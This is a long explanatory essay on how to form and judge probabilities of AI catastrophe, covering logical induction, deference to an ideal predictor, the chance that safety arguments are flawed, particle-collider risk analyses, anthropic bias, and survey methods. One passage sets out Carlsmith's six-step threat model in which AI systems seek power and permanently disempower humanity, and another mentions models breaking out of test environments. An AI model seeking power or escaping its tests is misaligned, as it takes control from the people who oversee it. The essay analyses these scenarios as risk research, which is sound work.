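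In 1950 the British statistician I. J. Good became one of the first to allow for reasoners who have not finished thinking. Good proposed a weaker kind of coherence under which their probabilities could change through thought alone, without any new observation. Good later called such probabilities dynamic and used chess as an example. Both players can see the whole position, but a player's credence in winning rises and falls during ten minutes of analysis. Mathematicians were in the same position with the four colour theorem, which says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. For more than a century every map they tried fitted the theorem, but nobody had a valid proof until Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found one in 1976 with the help of a computer. An all-knowing Bayesian would have given the theorem probability 1 from the day Francis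 Guthrie proposed it in 1852, but a mathematician who was 95% sure of it in 1950 was not being careless. In the same way, someone who spends a month thinking about AI risk, reads no news and moves from 5% to 15% may have reasoned perfectly well.

Ian Hacking, a Canadian philosopher, proposed in 1967 to tie the probability axioms to what a person knows. In his version, you must give probability 1 to a logical truth only if you know it is one, and a possibility stays open until you have ruled it out. People can know two facts without knowing what follows from them, because they have never put the two together. The betting argument then applies only to sure losses that you could have foreseen from what you knew.

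Hacking's version doesn't require omniscience, but it requires very little else. A person could give 99% to the 10^100th digit being a 7, share the last 1% among the other nine digits, and satisfy all of Hacking's rules. We need something beyond those rules to explain why 1/10 is better.

### Logical induction

The most developed explanation is logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues worked out at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They treat a reasoner's credences as market prices and ask whether a clever but limited trader could make unlimited money by trading at those prices.

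Every claim in some formal language, such as "the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7", has a share worth a dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts its credence in each claim as the price of that claim's share, and must buy or sell at that price.

Meanwhile, a slow and reliable process produces proofs. For example, a community of mathematicians might add a few machine-checked theorems to a database each day. The reasoner's task is to assign good probabilities to claims long before the proofs arrive.

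The traders are computer programs that run in polynomial time. On day n, a trader reads the prices so far and places its orders, and its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. This limit excludes traders that search through every possibility.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate the trader's net worth in every state of affairs that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader has never risked more than about $50, and it then gains 50 cents a day without limit.

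A reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can meet this condition. Their algorithm simulates more and more traders, gives each a limited budget, combines their orders, and searches each day for prices at which the combined orders can gain almost nothing.

That search would fail if traders could change their minds abruptly. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. At 49 cents it is worth a dollar and everyone should buy, while at 50 cents it is worthless and everyone should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to respond smoothly to prices, so that a trader who buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between. Public forecasts of catastrophe can run into the same difficulty, because governments may respond to an alarming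 forecast by preventing the disaster. Suppose that the real risk is 20% minus the published forecast. Publishing 20% would make the risk zero, and only a forecast of 10% would still be correct after publication. If governments acted only when the forecast passed some threshold, there might be no forecast that stayed correct once published.

Under this condition, if no quick method predicts the digits of pi, a logical inductor's price for "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents for more and more remote digits. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a program could sell a share for each digit and gain five cents apiece on average, while limiting its stakes to avoid risking an unlimited loss. A logical inductor's credence in each claim must also settle down, since a trader could otherwise keep buying low and selling high. And it learns to believe theorems before they are proved, provided a program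 can list those theorems quickly. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

This explains why 1/10 is a good credence for a remote digit of pi, but only as part of a policy for many such digits. All these guarantees concern the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the algorithm is impractical and may take extremely long to get there. They also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its credences are changed on any finite number of days, for example by setting them all to zero on the 23rd day. So the theory gives no grounds for rejecting any particular credence, whether 0.1% or 99%, that someone holds on a particular day about a one-off event.

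A better theory would not remove this limit. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell us at what odds to bet on a single mathematical conjecture, and that the most we can ask is that a limited reasoner learn to bet well over a series of questions. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, gives the reason. The best possible output for a single question is the truth, which a trivial program can print. If one tiny program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no", one of them perfectly forecasts whether AI will kill everyone by 2036. Even the ideal predictor with a limited computing budget could therefore answer 0 or 1 if it were judged on that question alone. We can only say what limited reasoning should produce for a class of questions, so we must again decide which cases count as similar. The way of averaging also matters. A forecaster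 who wanted only to limit the worst possible result would do best to say 50% on every question too hard to solve.

### Deferring to an unknown answer

A limited forecaster can still use the ideal without being able to compute it. Call the claim A, and let I be the ideal predictor's probability of A, which the forecaster does not know. The forecaster defers to the ideal if learning its number, and nothing else, would lead to adopting that number:

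P(A | I = x) = x.

Averaging over the answers that the ideal might give, the forecaster's present credence is then

P(A) = sum over x of P(A | I = x) × P(I = x) = sum over x of x × P(I = x).

A limited forecaster should report the expected value of the ideal predictor's answer. For the claim that a particular remote digit of pi is a 7, the forecaster should expect the ideal's answer to be 1 with probability 1/10 and 0 with probability 9/10, and so should say 1/10.

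Now take a forecaster who has examined an argument that some new technology is safe, and who thinks it 90% likely that an ideal predictor would put the risk of disaster at 0.1% and 10% likely that it would put the risk at 50%. The forecaster's credence should be

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0009 + 0.05 = 0.0509,

or 5.09%. The ideal predictor would never state this number. It would be about 50 times too high if the first answer is the right one and about ten times too low if the second is. But 5.09% is correct for someone in the forecaster's position. Imagine a hundred unrelated technologies about which the forecaster knows equally little. About ten have a risk of 50% and cause five disasters, and the other ninety cause about 0.09 of a disaster between them, which makes 5.09 in all.

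Trying to be close to the ideal can make a credence worse. A forecaster who stated the ideal's most likely credence, 0.1%, would match the ideal nine times in ten and be 5 percentage points away on average. One who said 5.09% would never match it and would be 9 points away on average. Yet the first forecaster would consider $1 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1,000 if the disaster happens, though such tickets would pay out $50.90 on average. A seller at that price would lose $49.90 per ticket on average. The critic's third premise wrongly equates distance from the ideal with inaccuracy about the world.

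Someone who is sure that the ideal predictor's answer is 5.09% could report the same credence, but would gain nothing from more thought. The first forecaster would gain a great deal, because finishing the analysis would move their credence to either 0.1% or 50%.

### Telling a legitimate gap from an error

Someone who really defers to an ideal has to satisfy conditions that others can check. The rule therefore does not excuse every p(doom), even if any number could be somebody's expected value of the ideal's answer.

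The first condition is that forecasters should not expect their own credences to rise or fall on average. The same algebra applies when a later, better-informed self replaces the ideal predictor. If you trust what you will think next year, after more evidence and more thought, your credence now should equal the expected value of your credence then. (Logical inductors eventually learn to trust their later selves in roughly this way.) The more likely direction of a change may still be predictable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing in 2023 about AI risk, gives the example of a boat on a river. You are 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead, and you think a waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 8%. A mile downstream there will be a sign if the river is safe. You expect, with 80% probability, to see no sign and become more worried.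 But your credence would rise only to 10% without the sign and would fall to zero with it, so the average is still 8%.

The larger a possible rise in your credence, the lower the probability you can consistently give it. Suppose your credence is now c, and p is the probability that it will later be at least ten times as high. Your expected later credence is then at least p × 10c. Since this cannot exceed c, p cannot exceed 1/10. Carlsmith's rule is that you should never give more than 10% to your credence later rising tenfold, or more than 50% to its doubling. A person who puts the risk from AI at one in five million has to be at least 99.99% sure of never reaching 0.2%, whatever AI systems do in the meantime.

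Many forecasts probably break this rule. Suppose someone's p(doom) is 10%, but they think it 80% likely that the next generation of AI models will be frighteningly capable, and they expect to be at 50% if it is. Even if their credence fell to zero otherwise, the average would be 40%. The stated 10% is therefore inconsistent with their own expectations, whatever the truth about AI. Carlsmith reports having made a similar mistake. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that AI systems advanced enough to be dangerous would arrive by then at 65%. That implied a risk of about 8% if such systems arrived. On reflection, he expected to put the risk much higher once he was actually facing machines that outdid people in science, strategy and persuasion, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

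The rule also applies to moods. Many people who worry about AI feel almost hopeless on some days and find the risk hard to take seriously on others. If a forecaster's credence in catastrophe is 20%, the probability that it will rise to 30% is at most 2/3. The probability that it will then fall back to 20% is at most 7/8, because the credence in survival would have to rise from 70% to 80%. Ten such round trips have a probability of at most (2/3 × 7/8)^10, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who expects that many swings is doing something wrong. One explanation, which Carlsmith takes from the researcher Katja Grace, is that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, a credence between those of the good and bad days would reflect more of the evidence than either does.

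This does not apply to changes in credence that you do not trust. Someone afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once the plane is in the air, but that is no reason to raise the estimate beforehand. A forecaster who finds that last year's 0.1% was careless should move straight to the better figure rather than keep the old one for consistency, even if last year's credences gave such a move almost no chance.

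The second condition is coherence across related questions, as far as the forecaster can see how they are related. An ideal predictor's probabilities are coherent, and averaging over its possible answers keeps a broader claim at least as probable as a narrower one. So a forecaster who defers to it will not say 5% for extinction by 2036 and 3% for extinction by 2046. Averaging also preserves sums, so if the ideal's probabilities for a set of rival outcomes always add up to 1, the forecaster's do too. Logical inductors behave like this in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues describe groups of seven sentences in which exactly three are true, but it is hard to tell which. A logical inductor learns to assign the seven sentences credences that add up to about 3, well before it can identify the true ones.

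A forecaster who is unsure of the ideal probabilities can easily go wrong by multiplying credences. Suppose two companies build similar AI systems, and an ideal predictor would treat the two risks as independent and equal. As before, the forecaster gives 90% weight to the ideal probability being 0.1% and 10% to its being 50%. The forecaster's credence in a disaster at each company is 5.09%, but the credence in disasters at both is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 2.5%. That is almost ten times the result of multiplying 5.09% by itself, because a disaster at the first company would be strong evidence that the ideal probability was 50%.

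The third condition is that no cheap rule should do better. If you give each possible value of a digit 1/10, and someone shows you a quick test which proves that the digit is odd, you should move to 1/5 for each of the five odd digits. Continuing to say 1/10 would then be an error, although the ideal's answer is as far out of reach as before. Oesterheld and colleagues build their whole theory on this idea. Their reasoner faces a long series of choices, each between a payment equal to a remote binary digit of pi and a certain payment that varies from round to round. It estimates its own reward in every round, and it considers simple rules, each of which recommends a choice and promises a reward. They impose two requirements:

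1. In the long run, the reasoner's estimates must not exceed, on average, what it actually receives.
2. If a rule keeps promising more than the reasoner's estimate, the reasoner must keep trying the rule, and may go on rejecting it only if the rule falls further and further short of its promises.

One simple rule is to take the certain payment and promise that amount. The payment always matches the promise, so the reasoner's estimates must come to be at least as high as the certain payment. Another rule is to take the digit and promise slightly less than 0.5. Tests will show that the digit pays 0.5 on average, so the reasoner cannot keep rejecting this rule either. The reasoner must therefore expect at least the better of the two amounts, and by the first requirement it must actually earn that much. If the digits are unpredictable, it can do so only by taking the certain payment when that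 payment is above 0.5 and the digit when the payment is below 0.5.

Nobody can test a rule for extinction in this way, because the event happens at most once. But a forecaster's method also produces answers to questions that do get settled, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year or whether a model will break out of its test environment. If extending last year's trend beats the forecaster on those questions, there is good reason to doubt the p(doom) that the same method produces. Anyone can check the first two conditions quickly, without waiting for outcomes. One forecaster could satisfy all three conditions with a p(doom) of 2% and another with 30%, so the conditions can expose an error but can't identify the right number.

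### Which ideal, and with what weights

Some philosophers hold that perfect rationality requires logical omniscience, so the person who says 1/10 about the digit of pi falls short of it, though with a good excuse. Much of this disagreement is about what "error" means. Saying 1/10 is not an error if an error is something the forecaster should have avoided. It is an error if the word covers anything an infinitely powerful mind would not do, but then all human forecasts are errors and the word no longer distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones.

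A more serious objection is that the rule depends on which ideal the forecaster defers to. Deferring to Laplace's intellect doesn't help. If physics is deterministic, the intellect's answer is 1 or 0, so the forecaster's expected value for that answer is the credence they started with. To learn anything from the rule, the forecaster has to defer to an ideal with limited evidence, such as the all-knowing Bayesian, whose answer depends on a prior.

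Suppose there are two such predictors, and their priors lead one to 1.1% and the other to 89.9%, as in the earlier example of rival frameworks for AI. A forecaster who learns both numbers cannot adopt both, and so has to weigh them against each other. Equal weights give 45.5%, and moving the weight on the second predictor from 20% to 80% moves the result from about 19% to about 72%. In the example of the digit of pi, the forecaster's weights express ignorance of a definite fact, but here there may be no fact about which prior deserves more trust. If there is none, the expected-value rule gives a probability for each way of weighing the predictors and no reason to prefer any of them. It would then be more honest to state the range, and the forecaster can still check every number in it for foreseeable drift and incoherence.

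Even a forecaster who defers to a single ideal must choose how to weight the probabilities it might assign. Someone who has no idea how large a risk is might spread credence evenly over the orders of magnitude from one in 10^100 to certainty, which gives an expected value of 1/(100 × ln 10), or about 0.43%. If the scale starts at one in 10^10 instead, the expected value is about 4.3%. Neither starting point is more defensible than the other, yet the choice changes the answer tenfold. The weights are also credences about the result of a long computation, so one could ask what an ideal predictor would think of them, and so on without end. MacFie leaves this kind of uncertainty out of the model to avoid the regress. Deference, like the betting argument, can therefore show that a forecaster's numbers are inconsistent, but poor weights will still produce a poor estimate.

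Forecasters also differ in what they know. Hubinger has seen evidence inside Anthropic that the public has not, so he should defer only to an ideal predictor that has at least his evidence. An outsider should defer to a different one, and Hubinger and the outsider could rightly give different probabilities until Hubinger shares what he knows.

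## Very small probabilities and the chance that the argument is wrong

A forecaster who has no time to analyse a danger usually relies on an expert who has done so. But experts, unlike ideal predictors, make mistakes. A small chance of a mistake hardly affects what the forecaster should believe if the expert calculates a risk of 30%, but it can affect that belief more than the calculation does if the calculated risk is one in a billion.

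### A one-in-a-billion risk

Suppose a scientific report concludes that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

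The report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it did. Then

P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The one in a billion now contributes almost nothing. If the report's scientists worked for another year and halved it, the total would fall by about 0.05%.

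The chance that the report contains a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retractions also miss many errors, because somebody has to notice the flaw and think it serious. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a wrong dose can kill. People who calculate catastrophic risks are presumably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but it would be surprising if they were many thousands of times more reliable.

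An argument can fail in its calculation, its model or its underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's used metric ones. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left the decay of lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of at most 8 megatons, but it was 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its actual age, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. Ord and colleagues therefore separately estimate the chances that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculation is correct. If each chance is 99.9%, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of failing.

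P(X | not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is wrong, is much harder to estimate. A bad proof that a bridge will stand does not make the bridge fall, so a forecaster who finds a flaw in a safety argument mostly goes back to what they would have believed without it. They would have believed that dropping a pencil carries practically no risk, and Ord and colleagues add that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. Few people would start from such a low probability for building machines more intelligent than people.

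Uncertainty about an argument can lower a middling estimate of risk as easily as raise it, but it usually makes an extreme estimate less extreme, because almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher and almost any alternative to Yampolskiy's 99.99% is lower. With a 1% chance of a flaw and a 50% risk if there is one, Hubinger's 10% becomes 10.4%, while Yampolskiy's figure falls to about 99.5%, which makes survival roughly fifty times as likely. Huang's 0% is the extreme case. If there is a 5% chance that he has missed something, and a 2% risk of disaster if he has, his credence should be 0.1%.

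Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their formula also applies to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The probability in their example would then be 0.9 × 10^−9 + 0.1 × 10^−6, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### The particle colliders

In the late 1990s physicists had to consider whether a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could destroy the Earth. Some feared that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert every atomic nucleus it met into more of the same. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without visibly destroying stars. An influential 1999 analysis used this argument to put the risk below two in a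 billion for each year of operation.

The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk it reported. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, did find a flaw. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, since nobody could observe that their own planet had been destroyed. By then the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year, so the original conclusion was right despite the flaw. This supports a high value for P(not A) and, at least in this instance, a low one for P(X | not A).

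Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva would create a black hole that would consume the Earth. A 2008 safety analysis by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used several arguments, so that if one failed, the next would still apply. Such black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they would be dangerous only if they could quickly shed their electric charge, which they probably could not. If they could, they would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. These three share some physics, so the chance that they all fail is higher.

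The analysis gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than 10^−40 at an Oxford conference. No argument is reliable enough to justify so low a probability. Even if the chance of a flaw in the argument were one in a billion, and the risk given a flaw were also one in a billion, that possibility alone would contribute 10^−18, which is 10^22 times larger than 10^−40.

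Ord and colleagues asked how unlikely a disaster would have to be for running the LHC to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster had to be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10^−7. With a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the probability of disaster if it was flawed had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low and asked for more analysis. A defender of the LHC could reply that it would make black holes only if some speculative theories of gravity were true, so 0.15% was easy to meet. That may well be right, but it is an additional argument of the kind Ord and colleagues were asking for.

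### What a clean record supports

The LHC began its high-energy collisions in 2010, and they have not destroyed the Earth. A longer record helps show how much this kind of evidence can prove. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, a period of roughly 80 years. If the risk were the same every year, three common methods would give the following results.

| Method | Calculation | Risk per year | Risk over the next ten years |
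|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound | 1 − 0.05^(1/80) | 3.7% | 31% |
| Laplace's rule | (0 + 1) / (80 + 2) | 1.2% | 11% |
| Jeffreys estimate | (0 + 0.5) / (80 + 1) | 0.6% | 6% |

The upper bound, 3.7%, is the yearly risk at which 80 clean years would happen only one time in 20. Higher risks would make the record even less likely, while lower ones, including zero, fit it better. The bound is therefore the highest risk that the record leaves reasonably plausible, and it would be a mistake to report it as a best guess. It is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean years.

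Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys estimate, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, do give best guesses. Both start from a prior over the unknown yearly risk. Laplace treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which amounts to adding one imaginary year with an event and one without. Jeffreys gave more weight to values near 0 and near 1, which amounts to adding half a year of each. The twofold difference between their answers comes entirely from the choice of prior. With no imaginary years, the estimate is the plain frequency, 0/80, and a forecaster who used it would call nuclear war impossible.

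The choice matters less in absolute terms when the record is longer. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, so 3/200,000, or about one in 67,000, is an upper bound on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. Nobody has built superintelligent AI, so it has no record. With zero years of data, both rules give 50%, the same as the principle of indifference. If someone counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, four years without a catastrophe would give 17% by Laplace's rule and 10% by Jeffreys's, and nearly all of either number would come from the imaginary years.

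All three methods also assume that the risk stays the same, though the risk of nuclear war was surely higher in October 1962 than in most other months. Smaller accidents can provide a better check. If a theory implies that minor disasters are fairly common, a forecaster can compare that prediction with the number that have happened, without waiting for a major one.

### Records that only survivors can read

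If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to observe the 200,000-year record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes lethal events look rarer than they are. This problem applies much less to the nuclear record.

In their example, there is an even chance that a gigantic volcanic eruption happens in a million years, and humanity has one chance in ten of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 planets like ours. About 500 have no eruption. The other 500 do, and people survive on 50 of them. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, only 50, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The inhabitants would conclude from their records that the probability was about 9%, when it was 50%. In general, if P is the probability of the event and Q the probability of surviving it,

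P(event in the past | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If nobody could survive the event, Q is zero, so the whole expression is zero no matter how often the event happens. Ćirković and colleagues think the bias affects estimates for asteroid impacts, giant eruptions, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares, to the extent that those estimates rely on traces left on Earth. We could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit the Earth within the last million years, because such an impact would have prevented us from existing.

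Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues from Bayes' rule alone that the historical record is not biased in this way. Suppose the probability of an eruption is either 50% or 10%. At 50%, 500 of the 1,000 planets have inhabitants and a clean record, and at 10%, 900 do. Being alive with a clean record is therefore 1.8 times as likely if the risk is low. A clean record would favour the lower risk by the same factor if eruptions posed no danger to observers, so on this reasoning the record needs no correction.

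People who believe in the shadow leave out the uninhabited planets, because nobody could have found themselves there. At a 50% risk, the share of inhabited planets with a clean record is 500/550, or 90.9%, and at 10% it is 900/910, or 98.9%. A clean record is only 1.09 times as likely at 10% as at 50%, so it is almost no evidence about the risk. Both sides accept the same numbers but disagree about whether our existence counts as evidence.

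A story by the philosopher John Leslie seems to favour counting our survival as evidence. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Those who accept the anthropic shadow can reply that the prisoner was alive before the shots, whereas no humans existed before the events that could have prevented us from evolving. With enough planets, observers would exist somewhere whatever the risk, and none of them would find a lethal event in their past. The disagreement depends on how people should reason about which observer they are, which philosophers have not settled.

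Many estimates do not depend on the answer. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving a nuclear war, the factor of 5.5 in the volcano example would shrink to about 1.06, so the 80 years since 1945 are fairly good evidence on either view. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting the objects in the sky. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem for catastrophes that destroy whole planets by considering when the Earth formed. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early in the history of the universe. The Earth formed more than nine billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such catastrophes are rare.

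### Chains of conditions

Without a useful record, a forecaster can divide the route to disaster into steps and estimate each one. The best-known attempt for AI is Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which asks for the probability that by 2070 people will have lost control of the world to AI systems. Each percentage assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, make plans, and understand what power would do for them: 65%.
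2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of them do seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

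Multiplying these gives 5.1%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for routes that skip a step, and he did not claim that the figure was precise. Low and high values for the steps gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and he later more than doubled it.

Yudkowsky calls the main danger of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any uncertain step more than, say, 80%. Six steps at 80% give 26% and twelve give 7%, so an author can lower the answer by splitting the same story into more steps. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one. Suppose that controlling AI is either hard, in which case each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, or easy, in which case each has a 10% chance, and that the two cases are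 equally likely. Each step on its own has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. The right answer is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%, because each step that happens makes it more likely that control is hard. Finally, a disaster may happen even if one of the listed steps doesn't.

Carlsmith accepts that these biases are real and that his product is a lower bound, but he replies that shorter arguments have a bias of their own. Some outcomes do need many things to go wrong, and someone asked directly for a p(doom) may overlook that. As a check, he rewrote the argument in three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He also rewrote it as an argument that humanity will be fine. He admits that this is a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in six steps and had made the versions agree. Giving the short and long versions to different people would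 be a better test.

The formula for flawed arguments also applies here. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the six steps misdescribe the danger, and that the risk is 15% if they do. The total risk is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 7%, up from 5%. This change is modest compared with the thousandfold one in the one-in-a-billion example, and similar to the point or two that Carlsmith would have added by instinct.

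### Bates and the geometric mean

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates argues that such chains have made people overestimate the risk, because forecasters use a single number for each step and ignore how unsure they are of it. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed the AI would be invented. Multiplying the group's average answer to each step gave 18.7%. Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, a computer picked a random respondent's answer to each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers.

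About half of the artificial forecasts came out below 3%. A single low answer makes a product small, and high answers cannot offset it because no probability can exceed 100%. Bates summarised the 5,000 results by taking the geometric mean of their odds (for two numbers, the square root of their product) and converting the result back to a probability, which gave 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the same forecasts was 9.65%.

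The method comes from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no aliens. Suppose God tossed a coin and made ten billion alien civilisations if it landed heads and none if it landed tails. The average number is five billion, but an empty sky would be no surprise, because the coin had an even chance of landing tails. The average is misleading there because the question is whether there are any civilisations, not how many. In the case of AI, the quantity that varies is already a probability, and averaging probabilities gives the right answer in the coin example. The probability of aliens is 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails, and the arithmetic mean of the two is a half, which is the probability that God made aliens.

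The arithmetic mean is the correct average for one person's credence because it follows from the expected-value rule. In the earlier example of a technology whose risk was probably 0.1% but might be 50%, that rule gave 5.09%. The geometric mean of the odds would give 0.2%, or one disaster in every 500 such technologies, when we should expect about 25. The two averages also conflict in Bates's results. About 5% of the artificial forecasts put the risk at 50% or more. If these were the probabilities of living in different kinds of world, those worlds alone would contribute at least 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% to the total risk, which is already more than 1.6%.

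There are respectable arguments for using the geometric mean to pool different people's forecasts, but Bates applied it to 5,000 artificial forecasts that each mixed answers from different people. Mixing removes the correlation between one person's answers to different steps. Suppose one respondent gives 20% to each of six steps and another gives 95%. Their totals are 0.006% and 74%, with an average of 37%. If a computer picks each step from either of them at random, the average falls to 3.6%, because almost every mixture includes at least one 20% answer. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the version of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the products of real respondents' answers tended to be larger than those of the artificial ones, which suggests that mixing lowered the forecasts. Bates had warned that the method was "incredibly brittle" when answers to different steps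 were correlated, and agreed that almost every respondent thought the risk was higher than 1.6%.

The 1.6% is fragile in other ways. When another commenter asked what would happen without the most extreme answers, Bates removed the lowest tenth and the figure rose to about 7%. Someone else pointed out that multiplying six random numbers between 10% and 90% typically gives about 1.5%, so the survey result probably depends more on the number of steps than on the respondents' answers.

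Bates also drew a practical conclusion that does not depend on the geometric mean. If the risk from AI is probably very low but might be very high, it is worth spending a good deal to find out which, because a society should give up some of the benefits of AI to avoid disaster only if the risk is high. But the survey could not establish that the risk fits this description, because Bates asked for single numbers. The same number can describe a random danger or ignorance about a settled fact, as with the airliner that had a random fault and the one that had an untested wing. The spread of answers therefore shows only how much the respondents disagreed with one another. To learn how unsure each of them was, Bates would have had to ask for a range.

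## The number a person states and the belief behind it

The 42 people in Bates's survey gave percentages, which Bates treated as their credences. But people don't necessarily hold credences as numbers. Someone who thinks a disaster very unlikely has to turn that feeling into a figure when asked for one, and may answer 3%, 0.1% or one in a million, depending on how they do it and how the question is worded.

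### Counting imagined cases

Someone at a village fair might wonder how likely they are to knock a coconut off its stick with one throw. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, argue that people do not look up or calculate a probability for such a question. They recall past throws or imagine new ones, and count the successes. With only a few cases, the raw share is often absurd. One remembered throw that hit would imply that the thrower never misses, and a lottery player who had lost every week would conclude that winning was impossible. So, in the model, people moderate the raw share by adding the same small amount, β, to both the successes and the failures. If N cases come to mind and S of them are successes,

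stated probability = (S + β) / (N + 2β).

With β = 1, this is Laplace's rule again, applied to imagined cases instead of years. To find a realistic value, Zhu and colleagues looked at how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" occur in a large collection of British English, and at the percentages people attach to them. The best fit was β = 0.27. If the event would turn up in a share p of all the cases a person could imagine, the average answer is

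(N × p + β) / (N + 2β).

Suppose a person's underlying belief is 0.1%, so that on average one imagined case in a thousand contains a disaster, and the person imagines ten cases before answering. About 99 times in 100, none of the ten contains a disaster, and the answer is 0.27 / 10.54, or 2.6%. Otherwise, usually one does, and the answer is 12%. The average answer is 2.7%, which is 27 times the belief. With β = 1 instead of 0.27, it would be 8.4%. A belief of one in a million would produce an average of 2.6%, so the answers would hardly differ between the two beliefs. The person would have to imagine about a thousand cases to bring the average for a 0.1% belief down to 0.13%.

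This may explain some odd poll results. According to a much-shared YouGov figure, Americans think one person in five is transgender. *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025) says nobody really believes the share is that high. With β = 1, a respondent who thought of three people, none of them transgender, would answer exactly 1/5.

Costello and Watts attribute the same pull towards the middle to faulty memory. In their model, people misread a fixed share d of their memories, mistaking successes for failures and failures for successes, and then report the share that seem to be successes, without correction. The average answer is (1 − 2d) × p + d. When d equals β / (N + 2β), which is 2.6% in the example, the averages are the same as the sampler's. Average answers about simple events therefore cannot show whether people are sensibly correcting for a small sample or remembering badly. The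 models do differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. In two experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that the sampler matched people's average judgements better. Which model better fitted the spread of individual answers depended on how many cases the researchers assumed people imagine.

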